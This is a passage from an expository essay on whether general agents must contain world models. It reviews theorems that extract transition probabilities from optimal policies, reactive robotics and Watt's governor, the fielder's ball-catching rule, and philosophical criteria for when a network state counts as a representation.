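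Someone then intervenes, for instance by fixing a variable at one value or shifting all its values by the same amount. The agent knows what the intervention was and must decide well without retraining. Richens and Everitt prove that if it decides optimally under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its score. The proof assumes that no single decision is best in every possible world. The result also has exceptions, in which the exact probabilities keep a variable from ever affecting which decision is best, but randomly drawn probabilities would almost never produce such a world.

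The intuition in *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* is that, to cope with changes, the agent has to take into account how the direct causes of its score work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on through everything upstream.

The extraction again relies on finding the point at which a choice switches. Suppose a doctor scores one point for each patient correctly diagnosed as having or not having a certain disease. On a ward where nobody has received a particular drug, 80% of patients are ill. Researchers cure some patients at random, leave a fraction *q* untouched, and tell the doctor what *q* is but not who was cured. The chance that a patient is ill is then 0.8*q*, so the doctor should answer "ill" only when *q* is above 0.625. A researcher who sees the answer switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 80%. If the switch comes at 0.833 on a ward where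 everyone has had the drug, the same calculation gives 60%. The researcher can therefore tell from the doctor's diagnoses alone that the drug reduces the disease.

Richens and Everitt also show that for imperfect agents with small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes. The condition on the agent is very strong, since it must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to yield only part of the causal model.

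Coping with a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues argue for this using an environment whose state has two parts that change together. Suppose a machine's motor overheats and its warning light comes on within the same time step. An agent that knows how often each action leads to a hot motor, a lit light or both can plan for any goal about them. It doesn't need to know whether the heat turns on the light or the light's circuit heats the motor, because the transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if someone disconnects the light, the motor stays just as hot in the first case and cools down in the second, so an agent that has to handle that change must know which case it is in.

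The reverse doesn't hold. Richens and Everitt show that the best decisions for one goal under all changes to the world also determine the best decisions for other goals. Their theorem left out agents whose actions affect the world, which includes most robots and game players, so comparing it with the 2025 theorem meant comparing results from two different settings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) closed much of that gap by proving a version for agents that do change their environment.

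### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem applied only to agents that never act at random and always see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the red and green buttons always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer learns nothing about the lever from its behaviour. Cifuentes therefore requires *δ* to be below one half. An agent that meets this condition must favour the better button whenever the gap between the options is large enough, so an observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The estimate is somewhat less precise than for an agent that never acts at random. For a probability of 0.3, *δ* = 0.1 and 250 pulls, the limit on the error is 0.043 instead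 of 0.031.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. Formally, "at most three balls from ten pulls" is a long list of permitted sequences of hits and misses joined by "or". The simpler goals from the experiment, a run of successes or a run of failures, have two options. Cifuentes proves that an agent that never acts at random and has *δ* below one half on two-option goals still reveals the transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, faster than the original limit of 1/√*n*.

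These goals can be almost impossible to achieve. Estimating a probability of 0.3 with runs of up to 250 would require the agent to choose correctly between 250 misses in a row and about 74 hits in a row, each of which has a chance of roughly 2 in 10³⁹. The theorem's only standard is the best possible agent's success rate, so the choice still matters even when both goals will almost certainly fail. But nobody could check by trial whether an agent had chosen correctly, and training that rewards success would almost never reward the right choice.

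Cifuentes proves that the extraction works even when every state of the world looks the same, so that the agent effectively sees nothing. After the first button press, the agent can act at random. In a finite world where every state can be reached, it will eventually find the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires, and each pull still releases a ball with probability 0.3. Acting at random is therefore as good as any other method, and the only decision that matters is which button to press first. If a blind agent makes that decision correctly for every *k*, its choices reveal the lever's probability, and by the theorem's standard it contains a model of the world.

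Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and traces it to the goals, which refer to the real states rather than to the agent's observations. The blind agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to observations, it could be optimal while knowing nothing about the hidden world. The result also depends on the lack of a time limit, and a penalty for delay might make it false.

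The theorem establishes that an agent needs certain information to succeed at these goals, but not how the agent got it. The blind agent, for example, could never have learned the lever's probability from its own observations. It would have to get this from a designer, or from training signals that indicated whether it had met its goals.

Goyal and Yadav also allow hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, but their method extracts probabilities for what the agent will observe next, which is closer to what an agent could know. The method relies on resetting the world so that the same history can occur repeatedly. The resets can be approximate, because returning the agent to approximately the same belief state adds only a small, bounded error. Nayebi's theorems, covered in the section on memory, address the separate question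 of how much an agent must remember about hidden facts.

### From the policy to the inside

The 2025 theorem lets us recover the world's actual transition probabilities, to within a stated error, from the policies it covers, so those policies carry information about the world. This is stronger than attributing beliefs to an agent. An observer can attribute beliefs to a thermostat, and classical theorems in decision theory let us attribute them to anyone whose choices are consistent enough, whether or not the beliefs are true.

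Richens and colleagues further conclude that any sufficiently capable and general agent must have a world model encoded in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations.

A lookup table shows what is wrong with that step. An agent could consist only of a table that lists the right action for every combination of goal and history. It would satisfy the theorem, and the extraction would recover the lever's probability of 0.3 from its responses to many goals. But the row for *k* = 2 contains only "green", the row for *k* = 3 contains only "red", and the agent consults one row at a time. While it pursues a single goal, its internal state has to hold only enough to find the row and carry out the action, so it doesn't have to encode the probability at any moment. The agent need not have learned anything either, since someone with a model could have filled in the table.

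Richens and colleagues accept part of this, since they say the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model. The conference paper and poster were titled *General agents need world models*, but the later version's title replaces "need" with "contain", a weaker verb that suits the proof better.

The best reply is that nobody could build the table. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* concedes that an infinite lookup table could imitate an agent perfectly, but points out that real machine-learning models have limited memory. The numbers support this. The experiment's small world has 100 combinations of state and action. Even if goals have only two options, with two steps each, there are more than 10¹²⁰ of them. If goals can have any number of options, Cifuentes calculates that the total grows doubly exponentially with depth. (Finite training data is a further obstacle,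 which a later section takes up.)

A real agent that handles all those goals must therefore work out its answers from something much smaller. An obvious candidate is the transition model, which in the experiment's world consists of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Combined with a planning procedure, it is enough for every goal. A feasible agent with such broad abilities therefore probably contains something like a model, but other compact systems might also work, such as a large collection of rules that each cover some of the goals. In that case, the theorem would guarantee that the rules together determine the probabilities, but not that the agent stores those probabilities in one place or in a form it could use for anything else.

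The reply is also much weaker for agents with fewer goals. The extraction needs only a small family of goals, and an agent that has mastered just those could easily be a table. In the experiment's world, 2,000 transitions with 250 values of *k* each would take 500,000 rows, and another 400 entries could record which way to go from each state to reach any other. The whole table would fit on a phone. Cifuentes's version strengthens the theorem by requiring success at fewer goals, but that success also reveals less about how the agent works inside.

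Even this table would be larger than necessary, because its designer could replace the 250 rows for each transition with a single number, the value of *k* at which the choice switches. These 2,000 numbers would amount to a rounded copy of the transition model, which the agent would consult for every choice. It would choose exactly as an agent with the full table would, so no test of their choices could distinguish the two agents.

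To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside, with probes and interventions. Richens and colleagues note that a probe could find knowledge that an agent's choices don't reveal, if the agent knows a lot about its world but plans badly. But they worry that interventions are circular. On this view, researchers who edit a supposed model and expect the agent's behaviour to change to match are already assuming that the agent copes with interventions, which by the 2024 theorem amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The worry would be justified if researchers took the matching change for granted, but in an experiment it is a prediction that can fail. It would fail for the 500,000-row table, because changing one row alters the answer to only one goal.

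## The view that responding to the current input is enough

An agent with few goals can get by on a table of responses, and some researchers think that much intelligent behaviour needs little more. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out this view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). While building simple robots, he had found that explicit models of the world hindered them, and that they did better using the world itself as the model. For example, a robot that relies on a stored map may hit a chair that someone has moved since the last update, which it could avoid by checking its sensors whenever it needs to know where the chairs are.

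Richens and colleagues reject Brooks's conclusion, but they write that the success of agents trained without explicit models on a wide range of tasks has largely supported it. They add that these agents may have learned models that nobody designed.

### Robots that check the world

Most roboticists at the time divided a robot's work into stages. The sensors supplied data for a model of the surroundings, a planner used the model to make a plan, and the motors carried it out. Brooks instead built his robots in layers that each linked sensors to motors independently. In an early robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger for nearer obstacles, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added a pull in that direction to the pushes. A further layer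 looked for distant places and steered toward them, overriding the random direction. No layer contained a floor plan, and the lowest layer would keep preventing collisions if the others failed.

Another of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks explained that the part of Herbert that found a can lined the robot up with it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would take a can that a person handed to it, even though it had no plan for that event.

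These robots did more than respond to the current input. They kept a random direction for ten seconds, and the exploring layer had to keep its destination while the lowest layer steered round obstacles. Critics nevertheless read Brooks as rejecting every kind of representation. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his reply that this criticism was invalid and that a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world." His position is milder than his slogan suggests, since he objected to a central, objective model with an entry for each thing in the world.

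The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. Two of the vehicles have a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and more light on a sensor makes the wheel connected to it turn faster. Suppose a lamp stands to the left, so the left sensor receives more light. In the first vehicle, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. In the second, the wires cross, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle speeds toward the lamp until it hits it. Braitenberg observed that people would call the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive.

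Braitenberg concluded from his early vehicles that it is easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out a machine's insides by watching it. Observers tend to guess a mechanism more complicated than the real one. He gave his later vehicles memory, but the early ones are a reason not to infer an internal model from behaviour just because it looks purposeful.

### Watt's governor

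The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar argument about a real machine in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). A steam engine that drives a factory should turn at a steady speed even when the steam pressure and the load change. Van Gelder imagined that a programmer might achieve this with a device that measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differed, the device would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and how far to move the throttle valve, move the valve, and start again. Such a device needs internal states that stand for the speed, the pressure and the correction.

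James Watt's governor controls a steam engine's speed without any of these steps. Leine (2004), in *The Watt Governor*, dates Watt's use of it to 1787 and describes how it works. The engine's shaft turns an upright spindle, from which two hinged arms hang, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward. The rising arms close the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens.

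If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at *ω* radians per second, the arms settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²) and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 54 degrees at 55 turns a minute, 60 degrees at 60 and 65 degrees at 65. An engineer may need this equation to choose the arm length, but the governor works without it.

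Van Gelder stressed that the engine's speed changes the angle of the governor's arms while the angle of the arms changes the engine's speed. Both changes happen at once, so dividing the process into measuring, calculating and acting is misleading. He preferred to describe it with equations for how the two quantities change together. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he extended the idea to minds with the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems," which he defended as an open empirical hypothesis. Philosophers dispute whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post about the governor by a writer who favours van Gelder's approach, dismisses mental representation partly on the grounds that nobody knows what a representation is.

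The governor has the same weakness as the proportional controller in the shaking machine. A heavier load requires more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. For that, the arms have to stay lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. If the valve lets in enough steam only when the arms are at 54 degrees, the engine will settle at 55 turns a minute and never return to 60. Removing that error would take an integrator. Watt's governor was good enough because factories could run with some variation in speed.

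### Running to catch a ball

A fielder can get to where a high ball will land by watching how the ball's image moves. This doesn't require predicting the landing place with a formula from physics, even though the ball will land several seconds later, somewhere the fielder has never looked.

Suppose the ball comes straight toward the fielder at horizontal speed *u* and lands after *T* seconds. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, then after *t* seconds the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation is its height divided by its distance, or *gt*/2*u*, which grows at a constant rate. This tangent equals the height in metres of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen one metre in front of the eye, so the image climbs at a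 constant speed. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed this out in 1968.

The following figures are for a ball that lands 60 metres from the batter after four seconds, with *g* rounded to 10 metres per second squared. Each entry is the height of the image on the screen, in metres.

| Time | Standing at 60 m | Standing at 75 m | Standing at 50 m | Running in from 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
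| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 seconds | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.80 |

The image slows down for a fielder who is too far back and speeds up for one who is too far forward. The fielder can therefore run forward if the image is slowing, run back if it is speeding up, and otherwise change nothing. The fielder in the last column starts 15 metres too far back, keeps the image climbing at 0.27 metres a second, and meets the ball as it lands.

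The rule works because the tangent is height divided by distance. As the ball comes down, its height falls to zero. If the tangent is still growing at that moment, the distance must have shrunk to zero too, so the fielder and the ball are in the same place. The fielder doesn't need to know the strength of gravity, the speed of the ball or where it will land. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so it also holds with air resistance, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

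Real fielders behave much as the rule predicts. In 1996, McLeod and Dienes filmed skilled fielders running forward and backward for balls from a machine, and reported that they kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. The fielders reached the right place just as the ball did, whereas a fielder who knew the landing point could have sprinted there and waited. In the same year, Oudejans and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether they could catch a ball when they had just started to run than when they were standing still. This would be surprising if people worked out the landing point before setting off.

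Those studies leave room for other explanations, because a fielder who predicted the landing point could take a similar path. In 2009, Fink, Foo and Warren tested the theories against each other by having experienced players chase balls in virtual reality and changing a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' movements matched the rule of cancelling the image's acceleration, rather than prediction of the ball's path or a rival rule that fielders run so that the image follows a straight line.

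The rule needs slightly more than the current view, because nobody can tell from a single instant whether an image is speeding up. The fielder has to retain a fraction of a second of the image's motion, but this information doesn't represent the landing point.

Following the rule also doesn't prove that a fielder lacks a model. Belousov and colleagues showed in *Catching Heuristics are Optimal Control Policies* (2016) that a simulated catcher that plans with a model of the ball's flight behaves as the known rules prescribe if it has enough time to watch the ball. When its reactions are slow compared with the length of the flight, the best policy is to predict instead. The geometry shows that people can catch without predicting, and the experiments support the view that they do so in ordinary conditions.

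### What one fixed goal requires

A standard result in decision theory covers a much larger class of tasks. Suppose the agent always sees the full state of a finite world, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent seeks a fixed reward that depends on the state, and later rewards count for less by a factor *γ* per step. The greatest value it can expect from state *s* is then

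*V*(*s*) = maxₐ Σ *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) [*r*(*s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The history doesn't appear in the equation. If an agent acts differently on two visits to the same state, and one way of continuing is better, it could have continued in that way both times. So some optimal policy assigns a single action to each state, and an agent can follow it by input tracking. (A deadline complicates this, because the best action may depend on how much time is left. The agent then needs a clock in view.)

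How much an optimal policy reveals about the world depends on the agent's goals. A robot might have to choose between the lever that releases a ball 30% of the time and a button that never releases one. If it must have a ball at the next step, it should pull the lever, and if it must avoid having one, it should press the button. These choices would be the same if the lever worked every time or one time in a hundred, so they don't reveal the lever's probability. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next state while its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. They conclude that agents need a transition model only when they pursue goals over several steps, as in their main theorem.

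Maximizing a single reward, even over many steps, requires far less information about the world than that theorem extracts. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer learns about a world from being told its optimal policy. The observer starts by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The policy must be deterministic and use only the current state, and the reward can be any non-constant function of the state. With *n* states and *m* actions, the observer gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits.

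The proof first shows that almost every world has one best policy, because ties between policies require exact coincidences among the probabilities. It then shows that every policy is equally likely to be best. If action *a* is best in some state, swapping the effects of *a* and *b* there gives an equally likely world in which *b* is best. The *mⁿ* possible policies therefore divide the possible worlds into equal shares, and learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities to one share.

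Richens and colleagues used a world with 20 states and five actions in their experiment. A world of that size has about 95 trillion possible policies, so specifying the best one takes about 46 bits. It also has 2,000 transition probabilities, of which 1,900 are free, because the 20 for each combination of state and action must add up to one. Recording only whether each of the 1,900 is high or low would take up to 1,900 bits. An agent can therefore do its one task perfectly with a tiny fraction of the information in a transition model.

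This calculation also applies to an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state. It doesn't contradict the second theorem, because the two results measure different things. If a robot prefers one lever to another, an observer learns that the first works at least as often, but either lever's probability could still be anything from zero to one. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can even partially determine the probabilities from such a policy, which is true of each probability alone but too strong for comparisons between them.

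Harwood and colleagues call the 46 bits a lower bound on the agent's "implicit world model," though they make no claim about its form. The phrase is generous, since the 46 bits are just what it takes to write down one of five actions for each of 20 states. These bits do depend on the world, so a perfect input tracker has some knowledge of it, but that knowledge is stored in its fixed connections and covers only which action is best in each state. The result also depends on the observer's initial ignorance, because an observer who already expected one action to be best in most states would learn less from the policy. Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended the result to imperfect agents, agents with memory, or worlds that the agent sees only in part.

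### Absent things and abstract properties

In all these cases, the surroundings supply a usable signal. The engine's speed acts on the governor throughout, and the fielder can see the ball. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) accepted that such systems may need no representations, but argued that this shared feature prevents us from generalising from them. Other problems are "representation-hungry": they concern things that are absent, or properties that are abstract.

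An agent gets no signal from something absent, such as tomorrow's coffee or a cue that has vanished. In Clark and Toribio's example, a macaque avoids fighting a rival it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, who might come to the rival's aid. It keeps avoiding that rival long after the grooming has stopped. An abstract property does affect the senses, but not in a consistent way. For instance, the pope's ring and robe both belong to him but look nothing alike. To respond to such a property, a system seems to need an inner state that groups very different inputs together. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained these cases without representations, not that such an explanation was impossible.

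Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, answers that the challenge assumes too much. Even when a thing is absent, the surroundings often contain information about it. A visitor to Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral, 60 kilometres away, by following signs and asking people. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Many wasps mark the places they visit with chemicals and can later smell where they have been. Robots without memory have solved T-mazes using their position relative to the walls. Facchin suggests that macaques may not need a record of past grooming either, since rank often shows in posture and allies tend to stay close together.

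These examples show that absence alone doesn't force an agent to keep an internal state. In several of them, though, the agent relies on information stored outside it. The wasp's mark on a leaf works only if it lasts until the wasp returns. The visitor to Milan counts three metro stops, which she couldn't do from the current view alone, although she could read the station signs instead. If a macaque avoids a rival because it has learned to associate that rival with the female, it has still kept something from when it saw them together. Facchin's claim is about surroundings in general, and it doesn't help in the dark corridor, where neither the view nor the agent's position depends on the light.

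Facchin also addresses abstract properties, using a network that Gorman and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell metal cylinders, standing in for mines, from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo distinguishes the two, yet a version with no hidden units did fairly well. Adding twelve hidden units raised accuracy on new echoes from about 73% to about 90% in one of the two series of tests. But even the larger network only recoded the current echo, as the exclusive-or network recoded its two inputs. Detecting an abstract property may require elaborate processing, and some philosophers would call the result a representation, but only responding to absent things can require a network to keep anything from the past.

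Some anti-representationalists reject the division between representation-hungry and ordinary problems. Facchin notes that, according to most representational theories, ordinary vision already deals with abstract properties, because a ball twice as large and twice as far away casts the same image on the eye. Anyone who can explain visually guided action without representations has therefore met the challenge by the challengers' own standards. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) likewise argue that cases involving absent or abstract things can't settle the dispute, which depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition need representations. That may be right about the philosophical dispute, but a designer can determine whether a network needs memory without settling it.

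### When tracking suffices

Input tracking works as well as any other method if the same action is best for a given input, whatever history led to it. This is true in a fully visible world with one fixed reward and at the lit junction, but not at the dark junction. Whether it is true depends on the task as well as the world. A fielder can ignore where the ball will land, but a commentator who has to name the spot while the ball is still rising needs to predict it.

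An agent with several goals can rely on its current input alone only if that input always includes the current goal. A robot that hears an instruction once and then sets off must remember it, even if it can see everything else.

The input also has to arrive in time. A fielder has many chances to correct course under a high ball that stays up for four seconds, but a baseball pitched at 40 metres a second reaches the batter in under half a second, and a person takes about a fifth of a second to react. Facchin reports that many theorists of motor control regard even an agent's own moving body as absent in this sense, because its signals reach the brain too late to guide fast movements. These theorists infer that the brain must predict where the limbs are.

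When a disturbance persists, responding to the current input is enough only if the task tolerates some error, as it did for the steam engine, or the agent can sense the disturbance directly and cancel it. A designer, evolution or training must also have supplied the right response to each input, and that response stays right only while actions keep having the same effects. Watt's governor copes with changes in load and steam pressure without distinguishing between them. But if a mechanic connected the valve backwards, the arms would let in more steam as the engine sped up, making it run even faster.

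## What makes an internal state a representation

The angle of the arms on a steam engine's governor rises and falls with the engine's speed and controls the steam valve. Whether the angle also represents the speed depends on what a representation is. Machine-learning researchers mostly avoid this question by calling any activation between a network's input and output a representation. This is harmless in engineering, but it means every network has representations by definition, so it can't help determine when training forces a network to build them.

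The slightly stricter view that a state represents whatever it correlates with is still too broad. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) point out in *What does it mean to represent?* that smoke correlates with fire but doesn't represent it in any meaningful way. Correlation also runs in both directions, so if it were enough for representation, fire would represent smoke too. And most states correlate with many things at once. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, the boundaries of objects and bits of texture, and correlation gives no reason to say the cells represent one of these rather than another.

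A state can correlate with something and have effects inside a larger system without representing that thing. In a row of falling dominoes, the second tile's fall correlates with the first tile's and brings down the third. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya observe that once we know the second tile fell, the first adds nothing to the explanation of why the third did. We therefore gain nothing by saying that the second tile represents the first.

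### More than a relay

In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) turned this complaint into a general demand. As a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1980s, Ramsey kept asking how the hidden units in neural networks functioned as representations. People usually shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" Under Ramsey's "job description challenge", anyone who calls a state a representation must explain what it does as a representation that a mere link in a causal chain would not do.

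Many standard examples from neuroscience fail this test. They rely on what Ramsey calls the receptor notion, according to which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it (summarised in Akagi 2018, *Representation Re-construed*). This notion covers edge-detecting cells and the fly-detecting cells in a frog's brain, but also the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap. Ramsey prefers to call such states "relay circuits or causal mediators."

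Models and simulations pass the test, because a part of a model does its job by standing in for a part of the thing modelled. Ramsey illustrates the difference between a relay and a stand-in with two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. The first has rods sticking out of its sides that act as relays. When a wall pushes a rod in, the wheels turn away from the wall. The second has an S-shaped groove inside it that stands in for the track. As the car moves forward, a small rudder travels along the groove, and the front wheels copy the rudder's direction.

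Which design works better depends on the track. If the track bent the other way, the first car would still get through, but the second, guided by its groove, would crash. The second car could still follow its original route if someone removed the walls.

Matching structure alone can't distinguish a representation from a state that only tracks its input. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so its positions mirror the order of the temperatures, and by that standard it would be a model of them. A groove that matches the shape of a track and steers a car along it is different, because it keeps guiding the car even while the track isn't affecting the groove.

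### Information that explains success

Ramsey credits the philosopher Fred Dretske with perhaps the clearest and most sophisticated defence of the idea that indicators can be representations. Dretske started from information, which in his sense can't be false. If smoke carries the information that there is a fire, then there is a fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) infers from this that if representing were just carrying information, nothing could misrepresent.

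Dretske's solution was to require that a representation have the function of indicating something. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" carries no information about the tank, but its function is still to indicate the fuel level, so it misrepresents an empty tank. People gave the gauge its function, but a state inside an animal can acquire one through learning, if the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

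This account suits trained networks well. Suppose a hidden unit happens to respond to the light in the corridor example. If its signal helps the agent turn the right way, training will strengthen the unit's connections to the output because the unit indicates the light. Ramsey is not persuaded that this is enough to make the unit a representation. For example, a gunsmith installs a firing pin because it moves when someone pulls the trigger, but few people would say that the pin represents the trigger.

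According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a representation has a relation to the world that a system can exploit, and it takes part in internal processes that help the system perform some task. The relation may be a correlation, as with the hidden unit, or a correspondence in structure, as with a map. Natural selection, learning or a similar process must have shaped the system to perform the task, and the content of the state is whatever explains the system's success at it.

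This helps to choose among the many things a state correlates with, but the choice can still be hard. In the corridor, the light is on the goal's side nine times in ten. A unit that remembers the light therefore correlates perfectly with the light's side and less well with the goal's. Yet the agent succeeds by reaching the goal, which suggests that the unit represents where the goal is and misrepresents it one time in ten. If the unit represents the light instead, it is always accurate, and the agent fails because the light was on the wrong side. Philosophers who accept the same general approach disagree about whether a misleading environment makes a state a misrepresentation.

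Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that history can't play any causal role. Training happened in the past, outside the present network, and a copy assembled by accident would behave in exactly the same way. That is true, but asking why the unit is connected to the output is asking about the past, and the answer is that the unit indicated something useful. The objection is stronger for someone who only wants to know how the network works today.

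### Detecting a cue and guiding many actions

The philosopher Kim Sterelny judges whether a state is a representation by how a system can use it. A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, which often means that a predator is about to strike. One cue produces one response, so nothing in the cockroach needs to stand for the predator. A monkey that has seen a leopard in a tree might avoid the tree, warn others, wait until the leopard leaves or take a different route to water. The state that records the leopard's position is not tied to any one of these actions, and what the monkey does depends on what else it knows and wants. Sterelny calls such a state a decoupled representation.

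Ward (2026) applies a similar test to states that direct behaviour toward an outcome. On this view, such a state is a representation only if it can bring about the outcome through different kinds of behaviour.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also use the term "decoupling", but they mean that a state can occur without the thing it stands for. If an agent remembers the light in a dark corridor and uses it for a single turn, its state is decoupled from its cause but not from its response. The reverse may be true for a monkey still looking at the leopard. The memory problems in the earlier sections require only decoupling from the cause. An agent needs decoupling from the response when the same hidden fact bears on several decisions.

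### Tests for networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, tried to turn widely shared philosophical conditions for representation into experiments. Harding divides the network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into the output. The activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property.

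A probe can test the first condition. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activations *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *Z*: *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*). A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, is never less than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so subtracting that error from *H*(*Z*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if a light is equally likely to be on either side, its side has an entropy of one bit. A probe that always gives the correct side a probability of 0.9 has an error of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.85 bits about the light's side.

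To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers alter the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about that property, while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way." Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a 99% chance and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, that is evidence that the model uses it. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have disturbed something else.

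The test for misrepresentation reverses the procedure. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They shift the activations toward "noun" without changing anything else. If they are right, the model should become more confident that the sentence is grammatical.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the first two ideas but drops the third. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman presents these conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they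 are necessary.

A map of Toronto illustrates what the conditions exclude. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's factory, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, as representation explains success. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A driver with an accurate map will reliably get lost if its compass is reversed. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well even with a map that is accurate only for the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation but can't be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes its own criteria for beliefs, also finds the misrepresentation condition redundant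 for its purposes.

These examples count against the claim that misrepresentation fully explains failure. They are weaker evidence against Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible. The faulty highway map does misrepresent the side streets, and Harding accepts that an incorrect state doesn't always harm performance. The two accounts will rarely disagree in practice, because a state that carries imperfect information will sometimes be wrong.

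Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose a stricter test than Harding's, and many networks that pass Harding's would fail it. They reserve the word "representation" for systems that could discover their own errors, as a person does when a supposed snake turns out to be a rope. If a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they argue, it has correctly detected wrinkles, and only an observer would call that a mistake.

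Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, did not try to agree on one definition. They describe three levels at which researchers use the word:

- At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information.
- At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both.
- At the third, the system must actually use it.

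The second level explains why a network would process information it already has. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. Later stages of vision can't add information about the object, but they can put it in a form that a simple decoder can read, which increases the usable information.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different work. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task may care only about which information is usable. The first level does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that shift the view sideways will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although the visual signals may carry as much information as before. Only the third level lets us attribute the error to how the brain uses those signals.

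### A learned world model

For Li and colleagues, as the first section explained, a world model is a state representation that a simple function can read from a network's activations. Their formal version has four parts. The function *α* turns the state of the world *w* into the network's input, *f*₁ is the part of the network that turns the input into activations, *g* is the simple function that reads the activations, and *φ* maps the world onto the simplified picture. The activations contain a world model if

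*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*),

at least approximately, for the states of the world in question. In other words, reading the picture from the network gives the same result as taking it directly from the world. Both *g* and *φ* must be simple, because otherwise the definition would fit almost anything.

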